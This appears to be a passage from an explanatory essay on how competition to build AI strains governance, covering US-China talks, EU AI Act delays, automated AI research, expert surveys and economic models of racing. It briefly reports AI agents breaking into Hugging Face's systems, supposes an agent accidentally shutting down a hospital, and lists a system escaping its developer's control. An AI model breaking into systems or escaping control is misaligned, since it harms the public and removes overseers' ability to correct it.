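The United States and China nevertheless agreed, during Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

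The two governments' accounts of their AI dialogue match closely except for the name. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and China's State Council confirming an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's new term, but a Chinese spokesperson said only that China "respects their choice of the term" (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

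American officials now use "super intelligence" for all AI, not only for the far more capable kind that researchers mean. The two sides need to agree on what counts as an incident before they can report incidents to each other, and using different words for the technology may make that harder.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. He also warned against illusions about their differences. The two sides could exchange test methods without the dangers of disclosing capabilities in a close race, provided the methods don't reveal what the models can do.

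The Commerce Department issued its new chip rule six days later, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. There, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with Xinhua's more general wording, in which Xi asked that AI remain under human control and didn't mention weapons.

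If Bessent's version is right, the agreement goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also address the worry about adversaries fighting at machine speed. But such a promise is hard to check, because a software update could remove the human from a decision without changing how the weapon looks.

Trump said at a press conference on 20 November that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins." The Chinese economist Cui Fan told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. As of 21 November, it was unclear whether officials had held the exchange due that month or opened the incident channel.

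In Roussel and colleagues' model, talks can help most when both states would keep a joint pause if they trusted each other, and do little when each would race regardless of what the other did. The September agreement doesn't include a pause for either side, but regular contact might give them better evidence of each other's intentions. McGuire calls dialogue a possible confidence-building measure, though he thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

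Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country, as agents built with OpenAI models did at the AI platform Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government that reports such an accident also reveals to its rival what its AI can do and where its controls failed, so it may be tempted to stay silent when a warning would be most useful.

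## How the pressure makes other governance problems harder

Competition to build AI also harms people who aren't taking part in it, including job applicants, borrowers and independent safety testers. It can leave testers with too little time, lead lawmakers to postpone protections, and push organisations to hand decisions to AI systems they can't check. It also gives developers a reason to automate their own research, which could make the other problems harder to manage.

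### Evaluators fall behind

When developers release models often to keep up with one another, outside evaluators have less time to examine each one before the next appears. Suppose a company releases a stronger model every eight weeks and a thorough outside review takes sixteen weeks, about as long as METR's findings on Anthropic took to appear. By the time a review comes out, the company has released two newer models. Hiring more reviewers would let evaluators cover every model, but each review would still come out after the company had released two more.

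Evaluators may also not know about models that a company uses only internally. Even when they do, their conclusions may not cover those models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had when METR wrote the review. METR could warn readers about this gap only because it knew about Mythos Preview.

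Tests can also become too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. METR found that Mythos Preview was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, describes evaluation methods in general as struggling to keep up with AI.

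These examples show that evaluators are behind, but not that competition is the cause. Evaluators would also fall behind a company without rivals if its systems improved as quickly.

### Lawmakers postpone a rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan. Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

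Competition could lead lawmakers to delay AI rules if they feared that strict rules would drive business elsewhere. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes the amendment to the Act as a response to industry demands and part of a broad effort to simplify EU law and stimulate competitiveness. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* adds that, according to media reports, large American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules and Washington had raised concerns.

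The European Commission, which proposed the amendment in November 2025, gave a different reason. Its executive vice president, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted standards, specifications and guidelines to be ready first. TRT World quotes her as saying, "This is not about backing down from the rules." Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that standards help companies turn legal requirements into concrete procedures. For example, a law might require a system to be accurate without stating how to measure accuracy.

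The standards were unfinished, and the bodies that would certify some products weren't ready. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that industry and member states doubted whether companies and regulators could comply in time. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the delay inevitable because the August date was practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

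Unfinished standards can explain a delay even without competition, but they explain the length of this one less well. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, says that under the Commission's proposal, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The final law kept only the December date. If the guidance is ready on 1 January 2027, companies will have five months longer than under the proposal. A fixed date also helps companies and regulators to plan, so this change doesn't prove that lobbying worked.

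Other parts of the amendment have little to do with missing standards. Lawmakers reduced the paperwork for companies with up to 750 employees and loosened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. During the negotiations, Parliament also tried to exempt AI in machinery, toys and medical devices, arguing that other laws already covered these products. But lawmakers also tightened the Act by banning AI tools that generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, after the chatbot Grok produced a wave of such images. They largely kept the August 2026 date for labelling AI-generated content.

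The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as support for companies that leaves the law's main provisions in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, mostly agrees that those provisions remain but regrets this. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that, despite its language about competitiveness, Brussels only gave itself more time.

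Unfinished standards probably made some delay necessary, while concern about competitiveness influenced what else went into the package and perhaps how long the delay became. As a result, people such as job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the protection. The case is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because the postponed duties mostly concern particular uses of AI rather than the training of the most capable models.

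### Organisations adopt AI that they can't check

Competition leads AI developers to release powerful systems quickly, and their customers find it hard to refuse those systems when rivals use them. Suppose a bank has ten loan officers who each decide 20 applications a day. A rival starts using AI, answers customers within minutes and lowers its fees. The bank follows, and its AI decides 1,000 applications a day. If the officers spend as long reviewing each decision as they used to spend making one, they can review only 200 a day. To review all 1,000, they would have to spend less than five minutes on each instead of 24.

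The bank can still check the AI's decisions. Officers who review a random 200 each day will soon know how often the AI makes ordinary mistakes. But a serious error that occurs once in 100,000 decisions will happen about every 100 working days, and the officers will see only one in five of them. Reviewing also takes people who can recognise a bad decision, and the bank may lose that skill once its officers stop deciding cases themselves. Going back to human decisions would then mean hiring and training new staff while the rival keeps its lower fees.

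Competition corrects some of these errors. A bank whose AI approves bad loans loses money and has good reason to find out why. It has much less reason to look for reliable applicants the AI turned down, since the applicants bear most of the loss and may never learn about the mistake.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, expects a similar problem in intelligence agencies. They collect more data than their analysts can read, so they have a strong incentive to let AI choose what deserves attention. Analysts may then mistake the AI's speed and scale for accuracy, and follow up the patterns it picks out while neglecting others. If their conclusions become part of the AI's data, analysts may consider fewer and fewer explanations. This is a prediction, and outsiders can rarely examine the agencies' work.

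Experts disagree about how serious overreliance on AI and its unsafe use are. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. One participant wrote that users gradually stop being suspicious of systems that are nearly always accurate. Another thought that incentives would lead companies buying AI to ignore even effective ways of reducing overreliance. A third pointed out that small firms face pressure from early adopters but lack the money and skills to benefit as much. Yet overreliance and unsafe use ranked only 20th in expected severity, though they ranked eighth when all the participants chose the three risks that worried them most.

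### Developers automate their own research

AI developers face the same difficulty when they use AI to build AI. By Alphabet's count, AI generates half of the new code at Google. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Anthropic describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

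1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose writing code takes 80 percent of a project's time and reviewing it takes 20 percent. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the whole project becomes 3.6 times as fast. Doubling the writing speed from there would raise that figure only to 4.2, while halving the review time instead would raise it to 5.6. The better AI gets at writing code, the more a company in a race can gain by cutting human review. The company could also let AI do the reviewing, but then a weakness that the writing and reviewing systems share might go unnoticed.

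Anthropic published broader figures in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent six months earlier. These figures have limits. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any bias in the models' judgement affects the result. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. The figures also cover only one company, which has a commercial interest in showing how capable its product is.

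Claude's share of the work also differs from how much it speeds up the research. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. This assumes that the share is measured in working time and that the tasks are done one after another. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier must therefore also reflect other things, such as the help Claude gives with work that people lead.

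METR had already criticised the way Anthropic assessed automated research in its February report. It cited its own studies showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic had used. It also objected that Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that research could speed up considerably before AI automated it completely.

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that this evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The report also warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. Competition makes the evidence scarcer by giving companies a reason for secrecy, as with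 Anthropic's redactions.

A developer without rivals would still want to automate research to make it faster and cheaper, but it could limit the pace to what its reviewers can handle. In a close race, a developer that did this may fall further behind each month if a competitor uses its better AI to improve the next system. If developers sped up instead, evaluators and lawmakers would have even less time than they do now. Automation could also speed up safety research and improve defences against misuse, but nobody yet knows whether those benefits would keep up with the dangers.

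### Kilian's account of structural risk

Kilian offers a framework for connecting cases like these. He divides structural risk, the kind that comes from incentives and circumstances, into three categories.

Kilian's first category, antecedent structural causes, covers existing conditions that lead to a danger from AI, such as a race that drives a company to release a model before testing it thoroughly. In the second, antecedent AI system causes, the technology comes first and changes society, as when social media algorithms alter what people believe or an AI system makes it easier to design a biological weapon. Kilian adapted these two categories from Sam Clarke, who co-wrote the note on structural risk with Whittlestone. He added the third, deleterious feedback loops, because he considers them especially dangerous.

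The categories overlap, and Kilian concedes that it can be hard to tell which cause came first. The bank in the earlier example adopted AI because its rival did, which is a structural cause. The AI system then changed the bank by eroding its officers' skills, which gave the bank even more reason to rely on it.

Kilian names trust, power and incentives, along with opposites such as distrust and the loss of control, as the main drivers of structural risk. Each can operate at the level of individuals, companies, states or the whole world, and each affects the others. For example, a company that bypasses safety standards under market pressure is responding to an incentive, but it also weakens other people's trust in AI.

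Several of his examples can form a single loop that resembles the security dilemma. A state that doubts its adversary's restraint puts AI into its defence systems before testing it properly, the adversary speeds up its own programme in response, and the first state's doubts grow. Such a loop is called reinforcing because a change in any part of it eventually causes a further change in the same direction.

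A reinforcing loop can level off. Suppose the first state speeds up its programme by 10 percentage points, and each state then answers the other's latest increase with one 80 percent as large. The increases are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total across both states approaches 50. If each increase is instead 10 percent larger than the one before, the total grows without limit. Kilian's diagram of such loops shows whether each factor raises or lowers the next, but not by how much, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular race will level off or escalate.

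He hasn't tested his framework as a model. He proposes an index that would combine measures of how widely AI has spread, how far companies and armed forces have adopted it, how good AI policy is, and how dependent people have become on it. He also suggests computer simulations in which companies, states and individuals follow simple rules and react to one another. He reports no results from either. The framework can help people notice connections they might have missed, but it is hard to prove wrong because almost any sequence of events would fit at least one of its categories.

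### Two kinds of uncertainty

A developer may be uncertain about what its AI system will do and what its rivals will do, and each uncertainty can make the other worse. More testing reduces the first, but reducing the second requires information about the rivals' plans and progress.

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend another month testing a new model. The tests would lower a company's expected losses from accidents by 15 units. By waiting, it would lose 40 units if its rival launched first, and nothing otherwise. If each company thinks the other is 50 percent likely to launch within the month, it expects to lose 20 units by waiting, so it skips the tests. Both then launch knowing less about their own systems, although each would have waited if it had been sure that the other would too. In this example, a company tests only if it thinks its rival is less than 37.5 percent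 likely to launch early.

Other governance problems also add to the pressure. A company that can't tell what its own model is capable of will struggle to judge a rival's similar model from an announcement, so it may find it hard to lower that 50 percent estimate. It also can't convincingly assure a rival that its own model is harmless. The same problem arises between states. If an AI agent shuts down a foreign hospital's computers, the hospital's government has to work out whether somebody ordered an attack or the developer lost control. If the developer never learned what its agent might do, even an honest explanation will be hard to verify.

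Uncertainty can also encourage caution. If a company suspected that its model was unusually dangerous, it might value the month of testing at 25 instead of 15, and it would wait. Learning more about rivals can sometimes reduce safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that discover they are closely matched may take fewer safety precautions.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. In September 2025 they gave their first ratings and could explain their reasons. In October and November they saw the others' ratings and reasons, and could revise their own ratings. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

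For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause over the next five years. They rated only the risks they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in "competitive dynamics". The study defines this term as a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems.

Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. Concentration of power was only 0.02 points behind, so the exact order means little. The experts put the chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as usual at 16.6 percent on average, compared with about 21 percent for each of the two risks tied with it. Competition wasn't among the five most common choices when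 all the participants named their three biggest worries.

With "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate for competition dropped to 7 percent, a proportionally larger fall than for dangerous capabilities or weapons, which were both still at 12 percent. This might mean that the experts think the risk from competition is easier to reduce. But the study didn't specify the efforts, so participants may have imagined different policies. The scenario also assumes that companies and governments make these efforts, which competition discourages.

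The 16.6 percent is an estimate from surveyed experts, not a measured frequency. Saeri and colleagues warn that they chose these experts for their knowledge of AI risk, not their forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. In earlier forecasting research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters did. Nearly four fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America.

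"Catastrophic" also covers a wide range of outcomes, from the loss of $100 billion to the end of humanity. One participant noted that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would lose that much if they were out of work for a year, even if society was flourishing. It is unclear which harms to attribute to competition. Another participant revised their scores after reading the other comments, because many severe scenarios begin with competitors cutting corners. But the resulting disaster might involve a weapon or a dangerous capability, which the study counts as separate risks.

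The experts' opinions also do not independently confirm the race models, because experts who know the models may be repeating their conclusions. Saeri and colleagues cite Armstrong and colleagues' model in their discussion, and Han, who co-wrote the AI race experiment, is one of the survey's many contributing authors. The survey is better evidence of which dangers informed people think deserve attention, what reasons they give, and where they disagree.

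The experts agreed more about who should act. For nearly all 24 risks, their median rating for the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers was 4 or 5 out of 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high for most risks. The public scored only 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered the public and AI users the most vulnerable.

A rating counted as consensus if more than 60 percent of the answers matched the median and at least 90 percent fell within one point of it. The ratings for general-purpose developers met this standard for most risks, but the experts agreed less about who was moderately responsible. Saeri and colleagues think more evidence wouldn't settle such disagreements, because they concern how much blame belongs to those who contribute to a harm only indirectly. The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity, and the experts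 differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were.

The experts therefore assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments, the two groups whose decisions competition can distort most directly. Saeri and colleagues point out that a race penalises developers for taking precautions and tempts them to press governments for weaker rules. Both groups could then fail at the same time, although each was supposed to make up for the other's mistakes.

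## When customers, liability and common rules make safety pay

Customers can take their money elsewhere, so they may restrain a developer when its managers and its government fail to. When Dafoe argued in 2020 that competition erodes safety, a reader objected that competition often improves it. Parents pay extra for safer baby products, and car makers advertise crash protection. On this view, companies leave out a safety feature mainly when customers think it isn't worth the price, and the real problem is harm to people who aren't customers. The reader thought AI safety would not be a big problem if very powerful AI could kill only its developers and their customers.

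Dafoe replied that he meant only neglected safety, the part of safety that doesn't help a company win. He added that competition can push people to take risks even when they endanger only themselves.

Another reader brought up seat belts, which car makers took decades to fit as standard. The critic replied that buyers hadn't wanted them, since only 2 percent of Ford's customers had paid $27 for the option.

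### Ford's seat belts

Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that customers ordered seat belts on 11.2 percent of Ford's 1956 models. Ford claimed in a press release that one buyer in seven ordered them. Prices varied with what they included. *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, The Henry Ford museum's page on a sales catalogue, lists belts as a $9 option, while Ronan gives about $30 for a front pair with installation.

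Seat belts made a respectable start in 1956, when 11 percent of Ford buyers ordered them. In their first years on sale at Ford, power steering had attracted 4 percent of buyers, tinted glass 6 percent and automatic transmission 25 percent. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors, the other optional safety feature of 1956, reached 45 percent. Ford also ran short of belts, because its suppliers had been making about 50 buckles a month for aircraft and Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day.

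General Motors (GM), the largest car maker, had questioned whether seat belts did any good and had no plans to sell them. By late autumn 1955, a few weeks after Ford began advertising safety, GM offered them too. GM's response is an example of the mechanism the critic described.

Chevrolet, GM's main brand, pulled ahead in sales that winter, and in late January 1956 Ford's top managers ordered the advertising back to styling and performance. Many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", and The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* also says the campaign didn't increase car sales. Ronan disputes the lesson. Industry sales fell 26.6 percent that year and Ford's fell 25.5 percent, so Ford's market share rose slightly. Nobody knows what Ford would have sold without the campaign, but Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had hardly changed its own, which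 is enough to explain Ford's weak sales that winter.

Ronan also reports that GM executives pressed Ford to drop the campaign because talk of crashes would discourage people from driving. That story comes largely from Ralph Nader, who campaigned against the industry. If it is true, the companies were cooperating to avoid competing on safety, and more competition would have helped safety.

Nearly nine buyers in ten went without seat belts, although belts protect the person who pays for them and so ought to be an easy case for the market. Many people believed it was safer to be thrown clear of a crash, but researchers at Cornell University had found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Buyers also couldn't tell a good belt from a bad one. Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tried 39 brands in 1956 and failed 26 of them, including belts that Chevrolet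 and three other makes sold as options. The American Standards Association had considered writing a standard, but gave up after the car makers' association, which GM dominated, opposed it.

Ronan blames Ford's retreat for 200,000 unnecessary deaths over ten years. This figure is surely far too high. It rests on Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would halve the 40,000 annual deaths, and on the assumptions that the campaign would have put belts in every vehicle and that people would have worn them. Nash, a smaller company, had fitted belts to 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used.

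### Who notices when an AI system fails

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, described three conditions a market needs to reward safety. The company has to know how safe its product is, customers have to know too, and customers have to care enough to pay less for a less safe product. Askell and her colleagues expected these conditions to hold only partly for AI, since customers can't inspect a neural network and even its makers struggle to explain what it does.

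How far the conditions hold depends on the kind of failure.

| Failure | Who suffers | When the buyer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives wrong answers or stops working | The buyer | Usually within days |
| It leaks confidential files | The buyer and its clients | After the leak, if somebody traces it |
| It turns down good job applicants | The applicants | Perhaps never |
| It helps a stranger make a weapon | The public | After an attack, if somebody traces it |
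| It escapes its developer's control | Potentially everyone | Possibly too late to act |

A business that buys an AI system has good reason to pay for protection against the first two failures, and a developer that neglects them should lose customers. The buyer has less at stake in the failures further down the table. A bank gains nothing when its supplier spends a month testing whether a system could help someone make biological weapons, and the bank's service is just as good if a cheaper supplier skips those tests. They are the kind of safety work that Dafoe argues gets neglected. A developer's reputation can give it some reason to run the tests, because a bank may not want its name linked to a company that caused a disaster, but the bank would react only after the disaster had happened.

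The categories overlap in practice. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it easier to control, in which case customers unintentionally pay for some of the public's protection.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about markets. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their best example is the self-driving car. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, leads on safety and has done well. Cruise was more aggressive and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety caused much of this difference. But their sample is only four companies, including Tesla, whose case they leave open. By their own account, Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, which a regulator took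 away. Customers would have needed much longer to find out which company's cars were more dangerous.

They contrast cars with social media, where the algorithms that choose what people see are also a kind of AI. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on such algorithms, and market pressure did little to limit the harm people blame on them. It is easy to tell which car hit somebody, but researchers still disagree about whether an app contributed to a teenager's depression. A company can therefore escape the consequences of harm that has already happened if nobody can prove what caused it.

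### Liability and the size of a company's purse

If victims can sue, a developer has to take into account some of the harm it does to strangers. Liability makes carelessness less profitable without requiring a regulator to know in advance which precautions are worthwhile.

Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk of an accident that would cost $500 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so it expects to pay only $0.5 billion. It would expect to pay the same if the accident cost ten times as much. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would prevent $2.5 billion of expected damage but save the company only $0.25 billion, so a board that looks only at the money would reject it.

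A government could require developers to carry insurance. Because insurers would have to pay for accidents, they would have a reason to check how careful each developer is, and they could charge careless ones more. At least one car insurer similarly took 10 percent off the premium for drivers who installed two or more seat belts. But Askell and colleagues point out that the worst AI accidents could also ruin an insurer.

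Liability is also hard to establish when no single company is clearly responsible for a harm, such as people gradually losing trust in what they read online. Future generations can't sue anyone, and courts are slow. Askell and colleagues consider a case in which one company's AI suddenly becomes years more advanced than its competitors'. Neither customers nor judges could respond before the company had used its advantage, so precautions would have to come before the release.

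Even a company that could pay for all the harm it caused would face competition, and it would skip a safety test if it expected to gain more from moving faster than it would pay in damages.

### Giving away the prize

A Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would reduce what a developer gains from winning the race. Developers promise to donate much of their profits to good causes if AI ever makes those profits extremely large. The promise costs them little today because such profits are unlikely. Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model to test whether it would make the race safer.

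Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let *d* measure how little the companies care for the causes that receive it. If *d* is 0, they value the donation as much as their own profit. If *d* is 1, they consider it as worthless as a disaster. The winner then keeps 1 − *t* and gets *t*(1 − *d*) worth of satisfaction from the donation, which adds up to 1 − *td*. The loser gets the same satisfaction from the donation, so the two differ only over the part that the winner keeps, and winning is better than losing by (1 − *t*)*e*. Enmity was the gap between winning and losing as a fraction of the gap between winning and disaster. With the clause, it shrinks from *e* to

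*e* × (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*).

In the earlier case, the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1. Without a clause, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If *d* is 0.4 and the companies have pledged half the prize, enmity falls to 0.625 and the leader's safety rises to 0.32. If they have pledged 87 percent, enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader takes every precaution.

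Although the leader gives most of the prize away, this raises its expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.65. The share it keeps is worth only 0.13, but it also values the donation at 0.52, and it is now certain to get both. The loser's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.52.

Companies might also sign before they know who is ahead. With two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the original model gives a 23 percent chance of disaster, and each company would do better by pledging the whole prize as long as *d* is below about 0.4. Companies gain more from shrinking the prize when the race is more dangerous, so with five companies the same formulas raise that limit to about 0.67. The companies would then sign even if they would rather a rival won than have the money go to those causes.

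This result depends on every company signing. A company that stays out has as much reason to race as before, so Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined. A single company could then block it by refusing to sign, and so could a foreign government that forbids its developers to sign. The winner must also keep its word, though by then it may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues answer that companies have a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit themselves. That is true, but the incentive doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

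The clause also works only if the prize can be divided. Companies can easily give away profits, but a state can't do the same with military superiority, so the clause suits a commercial race better than the one between the United States and China.

### When careful companies can rely on each other

Askell and colleagues treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to do better by being careless. They ask what would have to change for a purely self-interested company to cooperate.

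Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 50 if both are careful and 40 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 30 and its careless rival gets 60. Each company then does better by being careless whatever its rival does, even if it trusts its rival to be careful.

Now suppose that customers or a regulator punish a company that is careless on its own, so that it gets 45 instead of 60. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be careful, being careful pays when

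50*p* + 30(1 − *p*) > 45*p* + 40(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above two thirds. If a government also supports a company that is careful alone, perhaps by buying from it, and raises its payoff from 30 to 35, then a 50 percent chance is enough.

These changes correspond to three of the five factors that Askell and colleagues identify: more trust, less to gain from exploiting a careful rival, and less to lose from being the only careful developer. The other two are a larger benefit when everyone is careful and a greater loss when nobody is. In the example, trust matters only after someone has changed the payoffs. Asking developers to trust each other is therefore likely to fail if carelessness is still the better choice whatever their rivals do.

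Companies compete repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because one that cheats today can expect its rivals to retaliate. But the rivals have to recognise cheating, and "careful" is hard to define when companies run different tests on different systems. A sudden leap in AI would also remove this deterrent, because the company that made it might not need anyone's cooperation afterwards.

An industry's efforts to regulate itself may work better when an outside authority backs them. American nuclear power companies founded an organisation that inspects their plants and spreads good practice, and American chemical companies started a similar programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear organisation generally has the better reputation. They suggest that this may be because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can impose meaningful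 penalties.

Companies can cooperate in this way and still compete on price and quality, though competition authorities would want to be sure of that. Drug companies race to market too, and Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety. They also note that arriving second can be an advantage, because a company can learn from the leader's mistakes. Where that is true, companies gain less from being careless in order to arrive first.

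### The laws that bind frontier developers

The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its stricter duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Makers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

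New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California has had a similar law since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

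These sums are small compared with what a company may gain from a month's lead. Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, New York's penalty for a first violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. A company that considered only the fine would often gain more by launching early and paying it.

The Commission's stronger power is to restrict a dangerous model or make its maker withdraw it from the European market. Losing a large market for a month takes away the head start the company gained by hurrying. How much this power changes companies' decisions depends on whether they believe the Commission would use it against a popular product.

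The state laws mostly hold companies to standards they write themselves, so a developer can no longer quietly drop a published precaution in the week before a launch. But if its framework allows weaker safeguards when a rival has none, the developer can presumably use that clause and still comply. The European duty to test and reduce risks goes further because it applies regardless of what the company's framework promises. It sets no minimum length for the tests, though, so a developer can still shorten them from six weeks to four if it can defend the result.

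None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. The common rule in the takeoff model did, and it cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 5.8 percent. But these laws do bind everyone who sells in the same market, which is more than a voluntary accord does. Askell and colleagues worried that AI companies could escape national rules by moving abroad. A law that applies based on where a company sells is harder to escape, though the company can withhold its best model from that market.

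### Can ordinary regulation end the race?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that regulation can stop a race to the bottom on safety, at least between companies. They point out that such races have been common, with examples in steamboats, mining, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. In each industry, companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents, and customers or workers couldn't judge the danger. Once regulation made companies bear those costs, they write, the race ended. Governments used inspections, liability and labels, and can choose the mix that suits each use of AI.

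This is a good argument about most of the cases in the table above. Hospitals' diagnostic systems and banks' loan systems are used in industries that already have regulators, and mistakes there are usually small enough to learn from.

Those industries all had their accidents first. In 1911, 146 people died in a fire at the Triangle garment factory in New York, and the state then rewrote its safety laws. A country can recover from a factory fire and write better rules, but it doesn't have the same opportunity after a virus is released or a model is copied onto thousands of computers. Askell and colleagues warn that waiting to see what goes wrong exposes the public to irreversible failures, which become more likely as people rely on AI for more important tasks.

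Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this. They consider a catastrophic loss of control speculative, because a system that misbehaves in small tasks won't be trusted with large ones. They want to stop misuse at later stages, for instance by screening orders for dangerous biological material. They exclude military AI from their argument and acknowledge two other exceptions. A company could be so large that its failure would bring down much of society, and regulators might act too late if people adopted AI very quickly.

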